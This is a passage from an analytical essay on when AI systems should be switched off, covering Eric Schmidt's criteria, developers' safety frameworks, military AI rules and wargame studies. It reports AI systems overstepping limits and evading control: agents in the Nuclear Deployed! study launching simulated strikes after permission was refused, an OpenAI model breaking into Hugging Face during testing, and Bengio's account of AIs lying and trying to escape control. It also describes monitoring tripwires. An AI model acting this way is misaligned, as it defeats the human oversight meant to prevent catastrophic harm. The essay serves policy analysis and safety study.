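Schmidt's claim about the industry is fairly well supported on self-improvement. Suleyman has warned about it, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported in 2026 that Anthropic wanted AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. Self-copying has strong support among scientists as a reason to switch AI off. Schmidt himself added the requirement that agents use a readable language, but he and the Beijing signatories who wrote about deception had similar worries about AI systems that their designers can't understand or check.

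There is much less evidence that the industry regarded weapons access as a reason to switch AI off. The Global Call comes closest. Its signatories include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. However, the campaign endorses no particular red line and warns that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views. The signatures therefore show support for limits of some kind, but not that Zaremba or Clinton would withdraw a model because an army had connected it to a launcher. Some developers had also published safety frameworks by then, which need separate treatment.

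Schmidt weakened the claim eight months after making it. At the Harvard forum in December 2025, he said that somebody would have to raise their hand and say "We just went too far." According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), he then added, "It is not agreed to where that point is." It would be odd for him to say this if the industry had settled on a set of points. Perhaps he meant that people agree on the kinds of danger but not on how much of each to tolerate.

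The Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, which predate all of these lists, do tie shutdown to a loss of control. Their "termination principle", which the Global Call for AI Red Lines cites as a precedent, requires that any AI system be shut down once people can no longer ensure meaningful control of it. This might be a better basis for a weapons rule than Schmidt's wording, because it would allow a supervised missile defence but still require shutting down a drone that nobody controlled any longer. But it would revive the dispute over what "meaningful" control requires.

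### Bengio and the problem of competition

Schmidt gave his list in response to Bengio, whose own TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI* (2025), had come three days earlier. Schmidt's interviewer, Bilawal Sidhu, said Bengio wanted AI labs to halt the development of agentic AI, meaning systems that can act autonomously. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate" but rejected a halt. He argued that stopping doesn't really work in a globally competitive market, so the task is to find guardrails for agents, and he gave the unplugging criteria as examples.

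In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Bengio writes that researchers see more deception and more attempts at self-preservation as AIs get better at reasoning and planning. In some circumstances, he writes, AIs cheat, lie, hack computers and try to escape control, and nobody has yet found a way to make sure that advanced AIs follow instructions. If he is right, every improvement in an agent's abilities also makes it more dangerous, and a developer who waits for a warning sign may be waiting for something the system has learned to hide.

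As an alternative, Bengio proposed "Scientist AIs" in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), a talk from later that April. These systems would try to understand the world without having goals of their own, and people could use them to monitor agents and keep them in check. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of "catastrophic risks" of agentic AI* reports him saying that Scientist AIs could still help with medicine and climate change, and that they should serve as guardrails for eventually developing safe agents. So Bengio wants safeguards to be developed before agents. This is less absolute than Sidhu's summary suggests, and both Bengio and Schmidt ask for guardrails.

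In the same report, Bengio also says that Canadian companies will very likely lose out if the United States and China have the most powerful AIs and Canada doesn't. In his 2026 abstract, he names the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the things driving the development of agents. He seems to think that this competitive pressure is real and that governments should regulate despite it.

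Schmidt's objection also applies to his own criteria, because unplugging a system is a way of stopping. Later in the TED interview, he imagined two rivals on the way to superintelligence, one of them six months ahead, and argued that the one behind could never catch up because progress speeds up as AI programmers take over the work. A company that unplugged its system at the first sign of self-improvement would therefore give up its lead when, by Schmidt's account, it mattered most. If competition makes it unrealistic to halt agents in 2025, it should make unplugging at that later point even less realistic.

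Schmidt could reply that unplugging one misbehaving system is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a whole line of research. He could also say that the owner has a selfish reason to unplug it, because a company gains nothing from a system that has escaped its control, copied itself onto someone else's computers, or uses a language its operators can't read. This is a reasonable reply for those three of the four items on his list, although a company might still gamble that it could regain control.

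Self-interest would lead an armed force to switch off an AI with direct access to weapons only if the system malfunctioned. The armed force grants that access because it expects an advantage, and it gets one if the weapon performs as designed. Schmidt's own objection about competition therefore applies more strongly to weapons access than to the other three criteria.

Bengio's proposal would not settle the matter either. If labs stopped building agents, an AI would be less likely to seek out weapons by itself. But under the working definition, a system can have direct access to weapons without having goals of its own. For example, an engineer could connect a program that only classifies vehicles to a launcher that fires whenever the program labels one "enemy".

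### Schmidt's case for AI-controlled weapons

Schmidt supported military use of AI-controlled weapons. On the Friday before the ABC interview, he told the US broadcaster PBS that the future of war was "AI, networked drones of many different kinds". He said the correct model was to keep the people well behind and put the weapons well up front, "networked and controlled by AI". Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* notes his caveat that humans should stay in the loop and keep "meaningful" control.

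Drones can be both "controlled by AI" and under "meaningful human control" if the two phrases refer to different jobs. The AI might fly the drones, keep them in formation and pass along what their cameras see, while a person decides what they attack. Schmidt's Bumblebee drone divides the work roughly this way, and the person keeps that role as long as they make a real choice before each attack.

Schmidt himself has named the main threat to that arrangement. Jaworek reports that he told an event held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers: "compression of time puts meaningful human control at risk". He also said that the systems are very powerful but make mistakes, and called a human in the loop a vital safeguard for nuclear weapons, drones and other autonomous weapons. He worried that machines would end up making critical decisions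 about nuclear use, which he called "Dr. Strangelove scenarios". These statements are hard to reconcile with his Harvard remark of October 2023 that AI-enabled war leaves no time for a human in the loop. If he was right both times, the safeguard will fail in the fastest fighting, and networking more weapons through AI is likely to make the fighting faster.

At TED, Schmidt seemed to think that US policy had already dealt with the problem. Right after the exchange about Bengio, Sidhu asked about military uses. Schmidt said he had done a lot of military work and still did. He then cited Directive 3000.09 as the rule "generally known as 'human in the loop'" and said that systems outside human control were "a line we can't cross". This is the common misreading of the directive, and it may be partly why he thought the weapons criterion needed so little explanation, since he would only have been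 restating an accepted rule if the Pentagon had banned direct access to weapons.

Gizmodo points out that Schmidt has been developing White Stork, a company that has provided Ukraine with AI drones, and that he invests in AI start-ups while lobbying Congress on AI laws. It accuses him of selling the solution to the dangers he describes, and says he "certainly hopes" his own companies will be the ones with the power to unplug AI. This is a fair warning about who he thinks should be in charge. It is a less convincing explanation of the weapons criterion, because a man who sells AI drones has little to gain from telling an audience that AI with direct access to weapons should be unplugged. His financial interest may better explain why the criterion is vague. A precise definition could have covered some of his own products, or might cover them after a software update, while "direct access" leaves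 that open.

### Sabotage between rival states

A month before the TED interview, Schmidt had endorsed a very different way of stopping an AI project. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a government crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. They wrote that such a project wrongly assumes rivals will accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide rather than move to prevent it" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).

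Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, for example by a cyberattack. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In their view, a state that expected sabotage would hold back. They say they are not advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, but describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers and suggesting ways to keep it stable.

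Schmidt acted out the less stable version at TED. He played a rival six months behind the leader, who would first try to steal the leader's code. If that failed, he would send in spies, and if the leader was well protected against spies, he would try to tamper with the model. His last resort was "Bomb your data center." Schmidt said that nuclear opponents were already having such conversations, and that the problem was probably five years away.

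In *Superintelligence Strategy*, sabotage is provoked by a bid for dominance or the prospect that somebody will lose control of a superintelligent system, not by an AI's access to weapons. A model in a data centre with no connection to any weapon could provoke it by being about to give its owner a decisive lead, whereas a cheap drone that picked its own targets would not, although it has all the access that Schmidt's criterion describes. Weapons matter indirectly, because part of the rival's fear is that the leader will gain the tools to "destroy me", as Schmidt put it, through what a very capable AI could invent or help its owner to do.

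In the paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are fairly welcoming to military AI. They support building more drones and bringing AI into military command, and they consider human approval most important for attacks that could escalate a conflict. Their position is looser than a rule that a person must approve every use of force. It is also looser than the criterion Schmidt gave at TED a few weeks later, unless by "direct access" he meant only access to the most dangerous weapons or only access that nobody had authorised.

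MAIM partly addresses the problem of competition. A company that switches off its own system loses ground to its rivals, but under MAIM the rivals disable the system, and they have strong reasons to want it stopped. If both sides expect sabotage, both may slow down. This helps only where rivals fear the same thing. Two states that are both arming drones with AI might each want the other to stop, but neither is likely to risk a war over a targeting program when it is running one of its own. Such a program would also be harder to detect than a large data centre, because the software that lets a drone fire without approval could arrive in an update that nobody outside the unit sees.

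*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race but finds serious problems with MAIM. It argues that sabotage would probably delay AI progress rather than end it, even if it held back the most advanced systems for a while, and that the threat of sabotage could lead to military escalation. The danger grows if AI projects become well protected against hacking and other covert methods, because the only credible threat left would then be a missile attack, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

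## What developers and governments put in their rules, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 and 2025, developers and governments wrote rules that they committed to follow, whereas the lists published by Schmidt, Suleyman and the Beijing scientists were not binding on anyone. None of the developers' or governments' rules made direct access to weapons a reason to switch off an AI system. The closest was a US ban on removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons, which applied to government agencies, not AI companies.

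### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. It also had to explain how the company would check whether a model was nearing a threshold and what it would do if the model crossed one. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a tripwire, but the response is mostly withholding, because the company is supposed to stop before anyone uses the model.

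The companies chose their own thresholds. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and did not specify which risks were intolerable. The day after the companies signed, 27 countries and the European Union gave two examples of such risks in a joint statement. One was a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. A model that an army connects to a missile launcher fits neither example, because the army is a state actor and has authorized the connection.

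The commitments are also limited to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. They don't cover a small vision model that identifies targets for a drone, even if it is connected to a weapon.

### What triggers a response

Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety frameworks by then, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the summit. All three frameworks have changed since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

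| Framework | Capabilities that trigger a response | Response | Main changes since 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Helping people make chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems with extensive access; automating research, above all AI research | Safeguards and published risk reports; a promise to delay only under certain competitive conditions | Dropped its unconditional promise to hold models back; no longer treats self-copying as a trigger |
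| OpenAI | Helping people make biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment at the "High" level; a halt to development at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Moved persuasion out of the framework; moved nuclear threats and self-copying to a list for further research |
| Google DeepMind | Helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; speeding up AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | Safeguards and a review before release | Dropped a separate category for autonomy; added manipulation and loss of human control |

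Where the frameworks mention physical weapons, they cover AI that helps people build or obtain them. An AI that fired missiles on an army's orders would not, by that alone, cross any of their thresholds. Self-improvement is the only one of Schmidt's four signals that triggers a response in all three frameworks.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" comes closest to the weapons criterion. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity to pursue goals by themselves and hide what they are doing. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply mainly inside AI companies for now, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors, but says it may later apply to systems deployed in government. A model inside a military command network that could quietly alter targeting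 data might well qualify.

Access alone does not meet Anthropic's threshold. It must also be plausible that the AI could carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. If an AI weapon system mistook a grain lorry for a missile launcher and destroyed it, it would have killed people without a human decision but would still fall far short of the threshold.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks is relevant to an AI that gains access to weapons without being given it. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI mentions the hacking of military systems as one way this could lead to catastrophe, which is close to Schmidt's case of an AI that decides to get access to weapons. The threshold doesn't address an army connecting a model to its own launcher,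 because that requires no hacking.

### Why weapons access fits badly

OpenAI gives five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, OpenAI must be able to measure it, and that harm must be severe. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

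Weapons access would probably fail at least two of these criteria. OpenAI could not measure it by testing the model, because the test would not show whether somebody had connected the model to a launcher. It would also be hard to call the outcome new, given the Harpy drone of the early 1990s. Severity is a problem too, since OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One armed drone falls far short of that, although a large network of them might not.

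These reasons seem to explain why the companies left out weapons access, without showing that they had to. The relevant column in Anthropic's table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned systems already depends partly on how people use the AI. Anthropic could add a line about models that release weapons without human approval. Finding out when a customer was using a model this way would be harder.

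### Weaker promises to stop

Even if a developer added weapons access to its framework, it might not halt development or deployment as a result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had promised since the policy's first version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026.

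In its current policy, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it can't commit to following the recommendations alone. It reasons that if one developer paused while competitors carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will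 then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. A model with direct access to weapons could stay below the threshold, and then neither promise would apply.

The other two developers also make allowances for competitors in their frameworks. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind says its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them. All three developers seem to have accepted at least part of Schmidt's argument about competition.

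Self-copying has also become less important as a trigger. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of self-copying ability it had originally chosen did not justify stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing. In 2025 OpenAI put the same ability on its list for further research. By the time Schmidt said the industry would want to unplug systems that copied themselves, two leading developers had decided that the ability alone did not require stronger safeguards. They might still have agreed with him about a model that actually escaped.

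### The halt at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's framework was tested in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during testing. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

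During the halt, some training and testing of Astra continued in more secure computing environments, while many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them there. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and described stronger safeguards for its release. Crossing the threshold therefore delayed the model and made it more expensive to develop, but did not stop it. OpenAI may have intended this, since its framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

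Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke out because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as a model it calls Sol. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

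OpenAI's tripwire is much more precise than anything on the public lists, with a defined alarm, a deadline and people with the power to act. But it works because OpenAI is watching a model on its own computers. To use the same method for weapons access, a developer would need a military customer's permission to monitor what happens to its model's outputs inside the customer's network.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, which its policy did not require, so that safety and security could keep up. It announced the pause on 30 November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. So developers were prepared to slow down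 in 2026, but because of cyberattacks, security and the pace of AI progress rather than weapons that their models might control.

### Three looser usage policies

Anthropic says that its framework is only one part of its approach to safety and that its usage policy deals with other concerns. A rule on weapons access fits more naturally in a usage policy, which covers what customers do with a model. But between January 2024 and February 2025, three large developers loosened their rules on military use.

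Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. OpenAI then removed the general ban on military use, but still prohibited customers from using its services to harm people, including by developing or using weapons. After The Intercept noticed the change, OpenAI said it had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

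The remaining ban on using weapons was the closest any of the three policies came to a weapons criterion, but it was open to interpretation. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril on systems that detect and respond to attacking drones, and said that this did not involve systems designed to harm people. That distinction is reasonable if the system shoots down only uncrewed aircraft. But a system that did this without human approval would have direct access to weapons under the working definition, so OpenAI was evidently considering whom the weapon might hurt rather than whether a person or the AI fires it.

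Meta's rules for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited use for military purposes, warfare, espionage and the nuclear industry. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies working on defence and national security, and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It extended the exception to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The prohibition stayed in place for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models succeeded against those of China and other rivals.

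A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool for military intelligence on an early version of Llama. Meta replied, correctly, that any such use was unauthorised, but it could not switch off a downloaded copy. Developers of open models can prohibit weapons uses in their usage policies, but they can't withdraw a model from someone who breaks the rule.

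Google changed its rules the most. On 4 February 2025 it removed its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, which covered weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The new principles do not ban weapons. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, so it can decide case by case.

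In a post explaining the new principles, senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The new principles dropped Google's rule on what it would help armed forces do. On the same day, Google published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which tightened its rules on what its models might help others do.

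There is a reasonable case for these changes, because a ban on all military use also excludes translation, logistics and defence against hackers, and a company that refuses such work may leave it to a less careful supplier. These reasons support a narrower rule on weapons, but none of the three companies replaced its old rule with one about who can fire them. They could have permitted military work in general while refusing to let a model fire without human approval, which is roughly the position Anthropic took with the Pentagon and which led to the dispute of 2026.

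### Laws that leave out armed forces

Governments have started to turn the voluntary frameworks into legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 explaining how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither law does much about weapons access. The code belongs to the EU's AI Act, which exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

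California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These include incidents in which an AI acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder or assault if a human did it. An AI that opened fire on a crowd would seem to qualify. But the definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the US armed forces are the customers most likely to give a model direct access to weapons.

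### The 2024 memorandum and nuclear weapons

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum directing US agencies to adopt the most advanced AI models more quickly. A companion framework set out what the agencies must not do with those models.

Many of the prohibitions protected people's rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer somebody's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Two others concerned weapons. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. They also could not remove the "human in the loop" from actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

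The nuclear rule is the only clear prohibition on weapons access in the documents discussed here. It is broader than Schmidt's criterion in one respect, because it covers actions that inform the president's decision and so applies to systems with less direct access to weapons, including software that analyses a possible missile attack. The rule allows AI in that work but requires a person to remain involved. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already stated the same policy, and the 2024 framework made it a rule on how agencies use AI.

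The prohibition was still a rule about withholding AI. An agency that broke it would have had to put a person back into the process, but the rule did not require anyone to switch off the model. Directive 3000.09 continued to apply to other weapons. The government has since repealed the memorandum.

The casualty rule may have been more relevant to daily practice. A commander who receives a low estimate of civilian deaths is more likely to approve a strike, so software that produces the estimate can influence the decision without access to the weapon. A rule that covers only who fires the weapon would not address that influence.

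### What Biden and Xi agreed

In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

This was the first time the two governments had jointly taken that position, and it partly achieved what Schmidt's commission had recommended in 2021. But the statement is not a treaty, provides no way to verify compliance, and covers only the decision itself. A system that wrongly reported incoming missiles to a president could still cause a disaster, even with a human making the decision. The American rule on "informing" decisions addresses that danger more directly.

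Still, neither government gave up much by agreeing. Their leaders have a strong interest in keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves and in preventing a machine from starting a nuclear war by mistake. With conventional weapons, however, an army may gain from letting a drone fire without waiting for approval. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries could agree on a broader limit.

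### Deactivation in the political declaration

The United States also led the drafting of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. It first published the declaration in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

The declaration is the only international document discussed here that mentions switching off military AI. It calls on states to have safeguards against failures, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". The wording closely follows the principle the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and has the same limitation, since it gives no reason to deactivate an autonomous weapon that works as intended.

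The declaration also asks only that states be able to deactivate a system. It doesn't oblige them to do so, and it lets the armed force that deployed the weapon decide what counts as unintended behavior. The original version of February 2023 included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, worded much like the later US rule, but the revised text that countries later endorsed left it out.

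## Simulations that give language models weapons, 2024 to 2026

The rules that developers and governments wrote in 2024 and 2025 mostly left out weapons access. This omission would matter less if language models handled weapons sensibly. Testing that with real weapons would be unsafe, so since 2024 researchers have given models control of simulated weapons and recorded what they chose to do.

In the largest of these experiments, models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons but quite often recommended threatening to use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 151 scenarios. It expanded these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total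 of 380,560 answers.

In about half of the scenarios, the model was asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate a crisis. It could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never recommended it. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues repeated an escalation prompt five times, shuffling the options each time, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

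Almost every pair of models differed significantly in how they escalated. GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 23% of its answers, and ERNIE 4.5 did so in 8%. If a developer withdraws its model, an armed force that switches to another may therefore get noticeably more or less aggressive advice.

### The first wargame and its scores

Much of this work follows *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The team simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days, with copies of one model running all eight. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ran from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models from three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination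 ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

No person approved any of the actions, so within the simulation the models were on the fifth rung of the ladder and had direct access to weapons.

Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six kinds and gave each kind a score.

| Kind of action | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De-escalation | Start formal peace negotiations | −2 |
| Status quo | Wait | 0 |
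| Posturing | Increase military capacity | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | 12 |
| Violent escalation | Full invasion | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | Tactical nuclear strike | 60 |

If the kinds are numbered from 1 to 6, kind *x* scores 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4, so each step up the scale adds twice as much as the step before. A country that opens peace talks, builds up its army and launches a cyberattack on the same day scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. If the other seven countries only wait, which scores 0, the average for the day is 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75. If the first country used a tactical nuclear weapon instead of the cyberattack, it would score 62 and the average would be 7.75.

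This average can mislead. From the neutral starting point, GPT-4 took no violent actions, but its frequent posturing and non-violent escalation gave it an average of 9.78, higher than the 7.75 for the imaginary day with a nuclear strike. Llama 2, an early model from Meta, had the lowest average of the five at 4.44, although it sometimes used nuclear weapons. Anyone deciding whether to arm a model should probably care more about how often it takes the worst actions than about its average.

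Nuclear strikes made up only about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in the neutral scenario, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. But they made up about 7% of the actions of a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions. One reason it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training evidently made a large difference, but Rivera and colleagues point out that people can undo it fairly easily.

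Even GPT-4 and Claude 2, which launched no nuclear strikes in 30 simulations each, could have a true strike rate as high as one simulation in ten, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Each simulation covered two weeks, and no armed force could accept a system that might start a nuclear war that often.

The models also built up their militaries from every starting point, and their scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single day. Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that reliably predicted these jumps, so it is hard to design a safeguard that takes effect just before one. All five models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

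### Comparing models with human experts

A model's willingness to escalate would be a weaker argument against arming it if people in the same position escalated just as readily. Few experiments have compared the two. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts who played the same wargame, about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear.

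The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. The differences depended partly on which model was playing and on whether the researchers told it to write out a discussion among the players or just state the team's decision. That instruction affected how aggressive the decisions were and how many actions the simulated team took.

When the models did write a discussion, the imaginary players hardly engaged with each other. The simulations also failed to reflect the backgrounds and personal preferences the researchers gave the players. This seems a more serious weakness than the differences in aggression. Armed forces have several people discuss a decision partly so that a cautious officer can argue with a bold one, and a model that writes both parts may not reproduce that argument.

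### Agents that ignored a refusal

Many of the proposed safeguards depend on a person refusing permission. In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would act despite a refusal. They ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3, acted as agents that could take catastrophic actions, such as launching a nuclear strike. The researchers expected danger to arise when helping with the task conflicted with an agent's training to be harmless and honest.

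Some agents took the catastrophic action. They sometimes launched the strike even after their simulated superiors had revoked their authority to act alone and refused them permission. Xu and colleagues also found that stronger reasoning often increased the risk, so better models may not solve the problem.

This result matters for the fourth rung of the ladder, where the AI prepares everything and a person approves or rejects the strike. The agents in the simulation could launch despite a refusal because the refusal was only text. A real launcher could have a physical switch that stays open until an officer closes it, which would keep even a disobedient model on the fourth rung. If the only barrier is an instruction to ask first, the model is in practice on the fifth rung.

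*Nuclear Deployed!* therefore gives a better argument for controlling the connection to the weapon than for switching off every model that misbehaves in a game. It also suggests that an inspector should ask both whether the procedure requires approval and what would happen if the software ignored a refusal.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had models play against each other for longer in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on those of the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

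On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose from 30 options between complete surrender and full nuclear war, without seeing each other's current choice. Sometimes an accident made a leader's action more severe than intended, and only that leader knew it was accidental.

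The table gives the share of games in which each model reached three levels.

| Model | Level of tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Full nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

According to the main text, accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although some footnotes describe them as choices. Gemini's one full nuclear war was deliberate. The first column may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it counts every action above a certain level, including threats of a strategic strike. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

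Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option the models chose was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It was restrained in games without one and lost them all. It won 75% of the games that ended on a set turn, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to the level of a strategic threat. Payne suspects that safety training had given it a high threshold for escalation that pressure could overcome, but notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. He also admits that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios they came with.

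A safety test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look cautious. This is a practical problem for developers, because a targeting unit with minutes to act would put the model under the time pressure that the test left out.

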